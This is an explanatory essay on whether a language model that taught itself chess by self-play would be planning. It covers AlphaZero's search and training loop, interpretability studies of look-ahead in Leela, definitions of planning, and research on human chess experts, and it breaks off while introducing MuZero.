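# Would a language model that learned chess by self-play be planning?

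## What is the question, and what does a reader need to know first?

Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, and for two decades the strongest of them relied on chess knowledge that people had built in. AlphaZero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, started with random moves and no knowledge of chess except the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that within hours of playing against itself, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a world-champion program.

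A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Many models go through further training to reason and act. Language models can play chess, but usually because their training included text about chess, records of games or the output of chess programs.

Suppose a language model learned chess as AlphaZero did, entirely from its own games, and became strong. Would its moves come from planning, which roughly means working out where different moves lead and choosing between them, or from a very large stock of learned habits? The answer depends partly on how planning is defined, since definitions differ, and partly on how the model gets from a position to a move.

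### Networks, engines and ratings

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that use adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The network inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero, has 15 layers, which are successive rounds of processing. It takes in a position as numbers and outputs a probability for each legal move. Each forward pass uses the same amount of computation, however hard the position is.

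In a language model, one forward pass produces a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Writing only a move takes a few passes, while writing a page of analysis takes hundreds. Researchers call the text that a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, about a public contest in which language models play games, says that this text from its Gemini 3 models covers piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety.

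Networks built for chess usually have two outputs. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, and a value network estimates how the game will end. AlphaZero has both in a single network, which Silver and colleagues write as

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where $s$ is the position, $\theta$ the weights, $\mathbf{p}$ the list of move probabilities and $v$ the expected result, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. If the policy output for some move is 0.7, that number carries no record of the lines of play behind it, or of whether there were any. An ordinary language model has no value output, but its token probabilities serve as a policy whenever the next thing to write is a move.

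Self-play is training in which a system learns from games against itself. In the simplest form, the rules determine the winner, and training adjusts the weights to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. AlphaZero's version adds a search through possible continuations of the game.

A chess engine is a program that plays chess. Conventional engines such as Stockfish examine millions of positions a second and score those at the end of each sequence of moves. They often use stored answers too. Silver and colleagues describe Stockfish as using an opening book, which supplies prepared moves for the start of the game, and an endgame tablebase, which holds the best move for every position with six pieces or fewer and some with seven. AlphaZero used neither. A language model can use an engine through a tool call. The model writes a request in an agreed format, other software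 runs the engine and returns the result as text, and the model continues from that text.

Elo ratings measure playing strength by predicting results. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 points about 0.91. Carlini (2026), in *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, puts the former world champion Garry Kasparov at just under 2,800 and modern Stockfish near 3,700. On the formula, a gap of 900 points leaves the human with about one point in every 180 games. That figure is loose, because a rating only has meaning within the pool of players that produced it. A rating from the website Lichess, one from official tournaments and one from matches between engines are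 three different scales, and much of the evidence on chess-playing networks comes in Lichess ratings.

### The conditions of the experiment

Five conditions define the imagined experiment, and each shuts out an easier explanation of the result.

- The player is a language model. AlphaZero fails this condition, and so does Leela. Leela's network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, but its input is the 64 squares of a board and its output is a move, never text.
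- It receives only the rules. This is less simple than it sounds. AlphaZero had an exact simulator of the game and used it during its search, so it could try a line of moves on a perfect board before choosing. A language model with no such simulator has to keep track of the board in its own activations or in what it writes, which is harder. In the cleanest form of the experiment a referee program rejects illegal moves and announces the result, and does nothing more.
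- It learns from its own games. Human games, opening theory and puzzle collections are all out. For short, these are the "book positions" that the model must not have to copy.
- No engine takes part in training or in play. The ban on engines during play is obvious. The ban during training matters because an engine's judgement can end up in the weights. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained large transformers on positions that Stockfish had annotated, and reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 against humans. No engine was running during those games, but Stockfish's searches had shaped every weight.
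- It becomes strong. For concreteness, say master strength, a rating of about 2,200 or more. Weak play would leave little to explain, and general-purpose language models have often played weakly. Liu (2026), in *ChessArena*, tested 13 of them over more than 800 games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that plays at the level of a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. Newer models can be much better; Google reports a large rise in chess strength from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3.

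No published experiment appears to meet all five.

The conditions do not specify the model's initial weights, and the choice affects what the result would mean. One version starts from random weights. This network has the architecture of a language model and writes its moves as tokens, but it starts with no knowledge of English or chess, so everything it learns about chess comes from the rules and its own games. *Mixture of Masters* mentions the closest familiar comparison, a small GPT-style model with 50 million parameters (weights). That model also started from random weights, but it learned by predicting the moves in a few million existing game transcripts, which the experiment forbids. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time and reached a rating of roughly 1,300.

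The other version starts from a model already pretrained on a large part of the written internet, including opening theory, annotated games and two centuries of chess journalism. Such text can be enough for a model to learn to play. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) describes the release of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct as the point at which a model could be good at chess without anyone having designed it for games. If a pretrained model then improves through self-play, we can't assume that it discovered its openings itself. Strictly, this version breaks the rule about book positions unless someone first removes the chess from the pretraining text, which would be laborious and probably incomplete.

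An answer for the random-weights version does not carry over to the pretrained one. The random-weights version is the better experiment on memory, but it is barely a language model in the everyday sense and has no words with which to analyse a position. The pretrained version is the kind of system people use, but pretraining introduces a confound.

### One move, five routes

A position small enough to check by hand shows the difficulty. White's pieces are in capitals and Black's in lower case (K is a king, R a rook, B a bishop, P a pawn). White moves next and can force checkmate in two moves.

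```
8   k b K . . . . .
7   p p . . . . . .
6   . P . . . . . .
5   . . . . . . . .
4   . . . . . . . .
3   . . . . . . . .
2   . . . . . . . .
1   R . . . . . . .
```

    a b c d e f g h
```

Paul Morphy, the leading player of the mid-nineteenth century, composed the problem as a child. (SparkChess' *Paul Morphy’s problem* gives his age as nine, and *Paul Morphy Puzzle* on Chess.com gives twelve.) Black's king has no moves. If the black bishop leaves b8, the rook captures the pawn on a7 with mate. White would therefore like to pass and let Black move, but after an idle move Black can push the a-pawn, and then White cannot mate on the next turn. The solution is to put the rook on a6, directly in front of that pawn. Black now has seven legal replies. Six are bishop moves, and each allows the rook to take on a7 with mate. The seventh is to capture the rook with the b-pawn, and then White's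 pawn advances to b7, also with mate.

A system could arrive at "rook to a6" by recall. The *New York Clipper* printed the problem on June 28, 1856, and it has circulated ever since. One reader's comment on the SparkChess page begins "Everyone knows this puzzle." The training text of a pretrained model very probably included the solution, perhaps many times. A model that learned by self-play from random weights had no such text, though it could still have stored positions from its own games.

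The move could also come from a learned pattern, like the many taught in chess lessons. Lichess' *Checkmate the opponent in 1 move* teaches the "Opera Mate", in which a rook attacks the king along the back rank while a bishop protects the rook. A player who has learned this pattern can use it in positions they have never seen before. The pattern behind rook to a6 would be something like "when the enemy king has no squares, block the pawn that still has a free move". A network with that pattern in its weights could give the rook move a high probability without representing the capture on a6 or the pawn's arrival on b7.

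The network might also look ahead internally, without writing any moves down. Within a single forward pass, some layers might represent the rook on a6, others the pawn capture and the mate that follows, and later layers might use that information to raise the probability of the rook move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, searched for this kind of process in Leela's policy network, which reaches a Lichess rating above 2,600 with one forward pass per position. Such look-ahead could follow only one line, such as the capture and the pawn mate, without considering the six bishop moves.

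A language model could also write the analysis out. The text might start with the idle rook move, show that the a-pawn then escapes, turn to rook to a6, go through Black's replies and end with the answer. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2025) describes models that learned to write a whole search tree as text before the final choice. An observer can read this written analysis, but it may not be what produced the move.

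Finally, the model could send the position to the chess engine Stockfish in a tool call and repeat the answer. The model would have to describe the position and copy the reply correctly, but Stockfish would compare the moves. The experiment rules this out, but someone who sees only the moves of a game could not tell whether the model had done this.

All five routes produce the same move, and a model might combine them. For example, a pattern might suggest the rook move and a written analysis might confirm it. The combination might change from one position to the next.

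Changing the position can separate some of them. With an extra black pawn on h7, away from the other pieces, rook to a6 no longer forces mate in two, because Black can push that pawn. A system that relied on memory of the famous corner, or on a pattern that covers only the corner, might well play the move anyway and announce mate. A system that worked through Black's replies would find the pawn move. But this test would not show whether the system worked through them inside the network, in text or in an engine, and a good enough pattern would also cover the extra pawn.

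### Why people care

Much of the interest in this question comes from a broader disagreement about what neural networks learn. One view is that they only interpolate between examples in their training data, and that what looks like reasoning is many stored patterns. The opposing view is that training can produce real procedures that work on cases unlike any in the training data. Jenner and colleagues describe the choice as between learned algorithms and "vast collections of simple heuristics or memorized data", and think the answer might help people predict what future networks will be able to do. Chess suits the question because people know how to write chess programs that search through possible moves, so they have some idea of what to look for in a network.

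Chess has already been used as evidence in that argument. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a DeepMind team said its transformer, which plays chess without search, was evidence against the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", systems that recombine their training text without understanding it. But the transformer had learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, a chess engine, so a sceptic could answer that it was repeating Stockfish. A model trained from random weights on its own games would have no stronger player to repeat. That would not rule out the curve-fitting view, since a network can fit curves to its own games as easily as to another player's.

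## What counts as planning?

A self-taught chess model could count as planning under one reasonable definition but not another, even if everyone agreed on how it worked. The main definitions come from reinforcement learning theory, behavioural experiments, and studies of the internal workings of neural networks.

### Using a model of the environment

*Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, defines planning as any computation that starts from a model of the environment and "produces or improves a policy". Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from reward, and a policy is a way of choosing actions. "Model" here means anything that predicts what follows an action, a sense unrelated to language models. The rules of chess predict perfectly how a move changes the board, but a player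 still has to guess the opponent's reply or check all the legal ones.

Planning contrasts with model-free learning. Suppose a rat is in a maze with two turns. Left-left leads to no food, left-right to food worth 4 points, right-left to 2 and right-right to 3. A model-free rat learns over many runs which turn at each junction has led to the most food, while a model-based rat learns the map and compares the routes. Both end up going left-right. Each rat is then placed directly in the box at the end of that route, where it now finds food worth only 1 point. On its next run, the model-based rat goes right-right for 3 points, while the model-free rat keeps going left-right until enough poor runs have changed its habit.

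Rats sometimes act from habit and sometimes from something closer to planning, depending partly on how much practice they have had. The psychologist C. D. Adams reported in 1982 that rats rewarded for 100 lever presses pressed much less after he made the food aversive, while rats rewarded for 500 kept pressing. A network that has played millions of games against itself might also come to rely on habits where it once did something closer to planning.

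The textbook definition doesn't specify when planning happens. If training includes a search, as AlphaZero's does, then planning improves the policy during training, even if the finished network chooses each move in a single forward pass. In the simplest kind of self-play, which makes the winner's moves more likely, training involves no planning. The network might still have learned to predict the board after a move and to use that prediction when choosing moves, but nobody could tell this from the training procedure.

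A language model that writes before it moves is harder to classify. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) distinguishes planning at the moment of decision, which predicts future states, from a more general notion of "thinking", which need not predict anything. For example, a model that learned to list its undefended pieces before each move, because doing so won more games, would be thinking usefully but not planning in the textbook sense.

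### Judging by behaviour

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, preferred a definition that ignores an agent's inner workings. They imagined a deep network that has learned from examples to imitate a planning process almost perfectly, and asked whether a definition should really exclude it. Their alternative was to look for three effects of planning:

- The agent copes with new situations in a space too large to memorise.
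- It learns from relatively little data, because the rules of a game are often easier to learn than the value of every position.
- It performs better when it has more time to think.

Researchers tested whether extra thinking time helps an agent play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent solved considerably more levels when it had to stand still for a few steps before its first move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this planning-like because an agent that can plan could use the extra computation to refine its plan.

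In chess, these criteria vary a lot in usefulness. A strong self-taught model would almost automatically meet the criterion of handling new situations, since most games soon reach positions that no one has played before. Data efficiency is a poor guide, because AlphaZero, which certainly searches, trained on far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. Thinking time is the most informative of the three. It applies to a model that writes an analysis before its move, but not to one that writes only the move, whose computation is more or less fixed.

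Playing better with extra time is weaker evidence of planning than it looks. A model could produce twenty quick answers and play the most common one. It would probably play better with more answers, even though none of them involved working out where a move leads.

### The giant table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block raises a more general objection to judging by behaviour. He describes a machine that can hold an hour's conversation by look-up alone. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. The machine finds the conversations that begin with what the two parties have typed so far, picks one, and types the next sentence from it. It converses as well as a person, but Block judges that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

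The chess version is a table with a good move for every position. Someone could fill it by running a deep search on each position and storing the result. The table would then play exactly like the search and do as well on any test based only on moves, but it would work nothing out during play.

Block also has his own chess example, in which Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with Black against one and White against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game. His play looks brilliant, and he is sure to score one point out of two, however little he knows about chess. Unlike the table, Jones gets his moves from people who see the current position, so he is closer to a language model that passes the position to an engine.

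The obvious reply is that nobody could build the table. John Tromp, a computer scientist, estimates that there are about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ legal chess positions. Leela's network has 109 million weights, so there are more than 10³⁶ positions per weight. A table for one player could omit positions that the player's own moves never allow. As a rough rule, this reduces the number to its square root, about 2 × 10²², which is still some 200 trillion positions per weight.

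Block considered the same reply for conversation, where he put the number of strings at around 10¹⁵⁰⁰. He answered that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because his target was a claim about what intelligence is. He also pointed out that anyone who adds "and it must not do this by a gigantic look-up" to a behavioural definition has conceded his point, since that condition concerns the inside of the machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. That objection seems harder to make for chess, because a perfect table would make no bad moves.

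Block is right that "plays like a planner" and "plans" have different meanings. But there are too many chess positions for an actual network to store a pure lookup table, so a strong self-taught model must be compressing its knowledge somehow. Compression alone isn't planning, though. For example, the pawn-blocking pattern from Morphy's problem covers a huge number of positions in very little space, but it doesn't predict what happens next.

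### Looking inside the network

Researchers who can inspect a network can also define planning by what happens between input and output. By this definition, a network plans if it represents a future action or outcome and that representation helps cause its present action.

The causal part is essential because being able to predict a model's later output from its activations doesn't show that the model is planning. Researchers often make such predictions with a probe, a small separate program that learns to read a piece of information out of a network's activations. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future numbers, but writing even numbers takes no planning. The paper therefore sets two conditions. A representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, and must also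 cause it to write the words that lead up to it. Suppose a model is writing "The capital of Texas is Austin" and already represents "Austin" when it reaches "Texas". If removing that representation stops "Austin" from appearing later, the model meets the first condition. It meets the second only if the representation also helped to produce the word "is".

Other work on language models uses similar criteria. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that a probe can detect from sites in the network that influence the output. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires an internal feature that represents a future word, and checks whether suppressing the feature removes that word from the output.

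In chess, the present move corresponds to the words that lead up to the later word. In Morphy's problem, a network might represent the pawn's mating advance to b7, and the important question is whether this representation raises the probability of rook to a6 now. Whether the representation also causes the later pawn move doesn't really apply to Leela, which receives each position as a fresh input and carries nothing over from its previous move. A language model that reads the game as a growing text can access its earlier activations, so both conditions make sense for it.

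A network can meet this definition and still play badly. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that in some puzzles Leela's look-ahead is present but other learned preferences override it. As the table shows, a system can also play perfect moves without planning.

### Look-ahead and search

The causal definition doesn't require the network to compare possible moves, which most people would expect of planning. In the podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told Filan that he and his co-authors would have liked to find a clear search tree but settled for a broader definition, in which the network represents moves it is likely to make and uses them to decide on the present one. He said the network might do this by starting from an attractive checkmate and preparing for it, or by considering several moves and judging each by what follows. His experiments did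 not distinguish between these two processes.

Only the process with several moves is search. In its simplest form, search chooses the move

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \min_b \; v(s_{ab})$$

where $s_{ab}$ is the position after the player's move $a$ and the opponent's reply $b$, and $v$ is a score for that position. The opponent picks the reply that is worst for the player, and the player picks the move whose worst case is best. For Morphy's problem, let $v$ be 1 if White can give mate on the next move and 0 if not. After rook to a6 all seven replies score 1, so the minimum is 1. After an idle rook move, pushing the black a-pawn scores 0, so the minimum is 0. The search therefore prefers rook to a6.

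Looking ahead along one line would fill in only one entry of that calculation. It would give the right move here, but it would go wrong in positions where the line looks good and the opponent has a better reply than the one it includes, which is where search is most useful.

Filan suggested a way to tell the two apart. If the network prefers a knight mate in a position that also has a rook mate, researchers could interfere with its representation of the knight's mating move and see whether it switches to the rook. A switch would suggest that the network had the alternative available. Jenner had tried something like this on a few puzzles, with encouraging results, but never turned it into a full experiment. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that Leela considers more than one line. For text, *Internal Planning in Language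 Models* (2025) draws a related distinction between how far ahead a model's computations reach and whether they include alternative continuations.

### Is there a line between patterns and algorithms?

A network that follows a line several moves deep could be running a general procedure, or it could have learned a very elaborate pattern that happens to include future moves. Jenner discussed this with p.b., a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong who had done his own tests on Leela.

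p.b. thinks the difference between pattern recognition and search is real and affects how much knowledge a network needs to store. Pattern recognition improves by storing more knowledge. A search algorithm needs much less because it works on any input, including unusual ones. If training moves a network from patterns towards search, the network should at some stage start replacing stored knowledge with the algorithm. Small networks do this on toy problems in a process called grokking, in which a network that has memorised its examples later learns the general rule. p.b. doubts that this happens in Leela.

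Jenner doubts that there is a turning point. He describes a scale from a literal look-up table to brute-force tree search with no rules of thumb. A system stores less as soon as it moves away from the table, so nothing special happens in the middle. He places Leela far from both ends. He also expects that most of its weights hold knowledge and patterns, so he and p.b. disagree less about Leela than about the shape of the scale.

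Ordinary chess programs support Jenner's picture. Stockfish and AlphaZero both use a great deal of knowledge to score positions, so they are far from brute force, and nobody doubts that they search. But p.b. is right that a general procedure should carry over to strange positions better than patterns do, and experimenters can test this. The share of weights that hold patterns is probably weak evidence either way, because a search routine might take up a small part of a network and use the patterns in the rest to score positions, as $v$ does in the formula.

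### How people do it

Human chess players plan if anyone does. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes the process in four steps: the player thinks of candidate moves, imagines them and the replies to them, evaluates the resulting positions, and decides. Players rely heavily on stored knowledge of patterns to find the candidates and evaluate the positions.

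In a 1946 study, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters considered better moves than good club players did, but not many more of them, and they did not look much further ahead. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master did far better than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but the advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon proposed that experts store familiar groups of three or four pieces, called chunks, and link them to typical moves.

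Experts may do more than recognise patterns. Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied a version of four-in-a-row played on a board of four by nine squares. The game is small but has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*. They fitted people's choices with a program that scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a row with a gap, and uses the scores to guide a search. As people gained experience, the search that best matched their choices became deeper. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* represents experts with a closely related program that searches about five moves deep. Van Opheusden's result differs from de Groot's, perhaps because de Groot compared only players who were already experienced.

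Grandmasters rely on pattern knowledge, so a definition of planning that excluded such knowledge would exclude them. Even if most of the self-taught model's strength came from patterns, it might also be planning.

### Which definition for which claim

For the self-taught model, the most useful meaning of "planning" is choosing a move by working out and evaluating the consequences of alternatives. This requires some search, though a few lines may be enough, and it allows any amount of pattern knowledge in the evaluation. Look-ahead along a single line falls short of it. The evidence that could support such a claim depends on the system:

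- AlphaZero's search is a program that people wrote and can read, so the textbook definition is enough. The search takes the rules of chess and produces a better policy.
- For a single forward pass, in Leela or in a language model, the claim has to rest on causal evidence from inside the network. If that evidence covers one line, it supports "look-ahead". "Search" needs evidence of a comparison.
- For puzzle-solving networks whose training gave them no search to copy, a gain from extra thinking time is a good first sign, and the inside of the network can then confirm or undermine it.
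- When a language model writes out an analysis, the alternatives are there to read. The open issue is causal again: whether a change in the analysis would change the move.
- In a call to Stockfish, Stockfish does the planning by the textbook definition. The language model may have planned to make the call, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

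## How did AlphaZero learn chess without human games, and which part of it plans?

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which learned chess from self-play, with a search program written by people. The search compares lines of play before each move, and it worked the same way in the first random games as in the matches against Stockfish. By the textbook definition, the search does the planning, but it depends on the network's evaluations, and the network learned by copying the search's results.

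### The training loop

The network's weights started at random values. AlphaZero then repeated this cycle:

1. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an expected result.
2. The search starts from these outputs and examines possible continuations. During training it runs 800 simulations, each of which follows one line of play, and counts how many of them began with each legal move.
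3. The program picks a move at random in proportion to these counts, so a move with 400 of the 800 simulations has an even chance. The same network and search choose the opponent's move, and so on until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the weights. The network's move probabilities shift towards the search's counts, and its expected result shifts towards the actual result of the game. The next games use the new weights.

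Silver and colleagues express the last step as a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + \lambda \lVert \theta \rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the actual result of the game (−1, 0 or +1) and $v$ is the result the network predicted. $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ contains the share of simulations that each move received, and $\mathbf{p}$ contains the probabilities the network assigned to the moves. The last term, scaled by a small constant $\lambda$, discourages large weights.

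Suppose the network predicted an outcome of +0.3 and the player went on to lose. The first term is then (−1 − 0.3)², or 1.69. If the search used 80% of its simulations on a move to which the network gave a probability of 0.05, that move adds about 2.4 to the second term. Raising the move's probability to 0.50 would cut this to about 0.55.

Neither target comes from human games, since the rules determine the result and the search produces the counts. At the start the network's outputs are noise, so they give the search little guidance. But the rules score checkmate exactly, both at the end of a game and whenever a simulation in the search reaches it. The network can therefore learn first to evaluate positions just before the end of a game. Once it evaluates those well, the search can identify good positions a few moves earlier, and the network can then learn to evaluate those too, and so on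 back through the game.

### How the search divides its effort

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search. The tree holds the positions examined so far, with the current position at its root. Each simulation starts at the root and follows moves until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this position, and the search adds it to the tree. The search then includes the evaluation in a running average for every move on the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

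On the way down, the search has to choose a move at each position. It takes the one with the highest score on this rule:

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

$Q$ is the average value of the simulations that included the move, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $n$ is the number of times the search has visited the move, and $N is the number of times it has visited the position where the move is played. The constant $c$ sets the weight of exploration. A move scores well if it has led to good positions, or if the network gives it a high probability and the search has not tried it much.

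For example, suppose a position has had 100 visits and $c$ is 1.5. The network gives move A a probability of 0.60, and the move's 60 visits have an average value of 0.10. Move B has a probability of only 0.05, but its 5 visits have an average value of 0.40.

$$\text{A: } 0.10 + 1.5 \times 0.60 \times \frac{10}{61} \approx 0.25 \qquad \text{B: } 0.40 + 1.5 \times 0.05 \times \frac{10}{6} \approx 0.53$$

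The search examines B next, although the network gave it a probability of only 5%. If both averages stayed the same and the search tried no other move, it would not return to A until the position had about 425 visits, some 330 of them to B. B would then have more than three quarters of the simulations, and training would push the network's probability for B towards that share. But if the simulations found a strong reply to B, its average would drop and the search would go back to A.

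In the program itself, $c$ is not quite constant. In the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018), Matthew Lai of DeepMind posted the settings, which include the numbers 1.25 and 19,652. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, write out the formula that uses such numbers:

$$c = 1.25 + \log \frac{N + 19652 + 1}{19652}$$

This gives about 1.26 at 100 visits and about 5.2 at a million, so a long search spreads its simulations more widely than a short one. During training, AlphaZero also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the root, with a weight of one quarter. Without this noise, a move with almost no probability might never get a simulation, and training could not correct the probability if it was too low.

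Minimax search assumes that the opponent always finds the best reply. AlphaZero averages its evaluations instead, but the result tends towards minimax because the selection rule also applies to the opponent's moves, so the best replies get most of the visits. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a neural network because the errors in its evaluations partly cancel out over many positions, whereas minimax can carry the largest error to the root.

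### Why copying the search makes the network stronger

AlphaZero's network can improve by copying a search that relies on that same network, because it plays better with the search than without it. It can keep learning from the search until that gap closes.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed this idea independently of DeepMind in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and named it expert iteration. The expert is a search that works out strong moves one position at a time. The apprentice is a network that learns to imitate the search and generalizes to positions the search never examined. As the network improves, it guides the search to better moves. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero in the same terms.

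Their experiments used Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a board of hexagonal cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The first expert was a plain tree search with 10,000 simulations per move and no neural network. A network trained to imitate it won 87 of 162 games against it without searching. When the researchers used the network's probabilities in the search, the combination beat the plain search in 97% of games. A plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%. In a longer run, later apprentices comfortably outperformed experts from earlier in training.

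The network's strength also depends on what it copies from the search. One version learned only which move the search chose, and another learned the share of simulations for every move, as AlphaZero does. The two predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. The researchers attribute this to shares showing when two moves are almost equally good, which lets the network concentrate on the decisions that matter.

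Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a form of the simplest kind of self-play, which uses no search. Starting from the same network, expert iteration learned stronger play faster and varied less from run to run. They credit the search, which considers several replies to each move it recommends and so is less likely to produce a plan that works only against the current opponent. The experiment used Hex on a nine-by-nine board, with far less computation than DeepMind used. It suggests that a language model trained by self-play without search would find it harder to become strong at chess than AlphaZero did, but not that it would be impossible.

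### The results, and the argument about Stockfish

Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in *Science* in 2018, a year after the preprint. They report that training for chess took about nine hours and that AlphaZero first outperformed Stockfish after four. According to the preprint, AlphaZero played 44 million training games, running 800 simulations in about 40 milliseconds to choose each move. Training was this fast because 5,000 of Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, generated games in parallel, for a total of about five years of chip time.

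The preprint reported that AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Chess players were impressed, but many objected to the conditions. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* includes a long comment from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. He pointed out that both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish's code for deciding when to spend longer on a move was useless. The version of Stockfish was a year old and ran with more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested, and with too little memory for storing positions it had already examined. Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans" because AlphaZero ran on custom chips that nobody could buy. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura also objected to the hardware. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the rival engine Komodo, said in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish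 In 100-Game Match* that AlphaZero had in effect built its own opening book, so a fair opponent should have a good one too.

The *Science* paper answered most of this with new matches. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish managed its own time. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero*, Stockfish had 44 processor cores, 32 gigabytes of memory for stored positions, and endgame tablebases, the same settings as in a computer championship it had won. In 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its score of 574.5 to 425.5 equals a lead of only about 50 Elo points, because so many games were drawn. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book.

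The hardware objection is harder to settle, because the two programs run well on different kinds of chip. In *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, the chess writer Albert Silver (2018) noted that the paper compared the speed of one of AlphaZero's chips to that of a high-end graphics card. He priced a card of nearly the same performance at $1,200, which makes the talk of a supercomputer look exaggerated, although AlphaZero used four of the chips. DeepMind never released the program, so outsiders could not rerun the matches, but they did reproduce the method. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, say that Leela, which volunteers trained on donated computers, passed AlphaZero's published strength in 2020. This kind of training clearly produces superhuman chess, whatever one thinks of the first match.

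The matches are much weaker evidence of how well the network plays on its own. AlphaZero spent a twentieth of its remaining time on each move. On the first move of a three-hour game that is nine minutes, or roughly 32 million positions at its average speed of 60,000 a second, compared with 800 simulations per move in training. Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second, a thousand times as many. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, reports that AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time but fell behind with a thirtieth. The network was the same in both cases and only the amount of search differed, so a good part of AlphaZero's strength came from search during play.

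In one position from the match, the search changed AlphaZero's choice of move. Silver and colleagues recorded the search tree after 100 simulations, 1,000, and so on up to a million. The search examined advancing White's c-pawn, but AlphaZero eventually advanced the d-pawn instead.

### People wrote the planning

Programmers wrote AlphaZero's search procedure, including the tree, the selection rule, the averaging and the rule for choosing the final move. They also supplied the rules of chess, which the search uses to work out the position after each move and to recognise the end of a game. Self-play training changes the network's weights, but not the search procedure or the rules it was given.

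*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces the combination of a search function and an evaluation function back to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had the same design. AlphaZero was also not the first chess program to learn from its own games. Silver and colleagues list several earlier ones, including Giraffe, which reached roughly the level of an international master in 2015. Like AlphaZero, Giraffe learned its evaluations by self-play and used a search that people had written, but AlphaZero learned more of the knowledge outside the search.

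AlphaZero's search is a planner by any of the usual definitions, but it would plan poorly without the network's knowledge. Earlier chess programs that used Monte Carlo tree search without a strong network were much weaker than conventional engines. AlphaZero could manage by examining only a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish because its network directed the search towards promising moves and judged the resulting positions well.

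The imagined experiment is ambiguous because a language model could learn chess "as AlphaZero did" with or without a search program in its training loop. If training included search, strong play in a single forward pass could come from having learned the search's conclusions, much as a person can know that a trap is dangerous without working out why.

### Learning the rules as well

A language model would usually have to do without AlphaZero's perfect simulator of chess, and DeepMind's later program MuZero shows that a learned substitute can be good enough. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules inside the search with a neural network. It has three parts:

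$$s^0 = h(o), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

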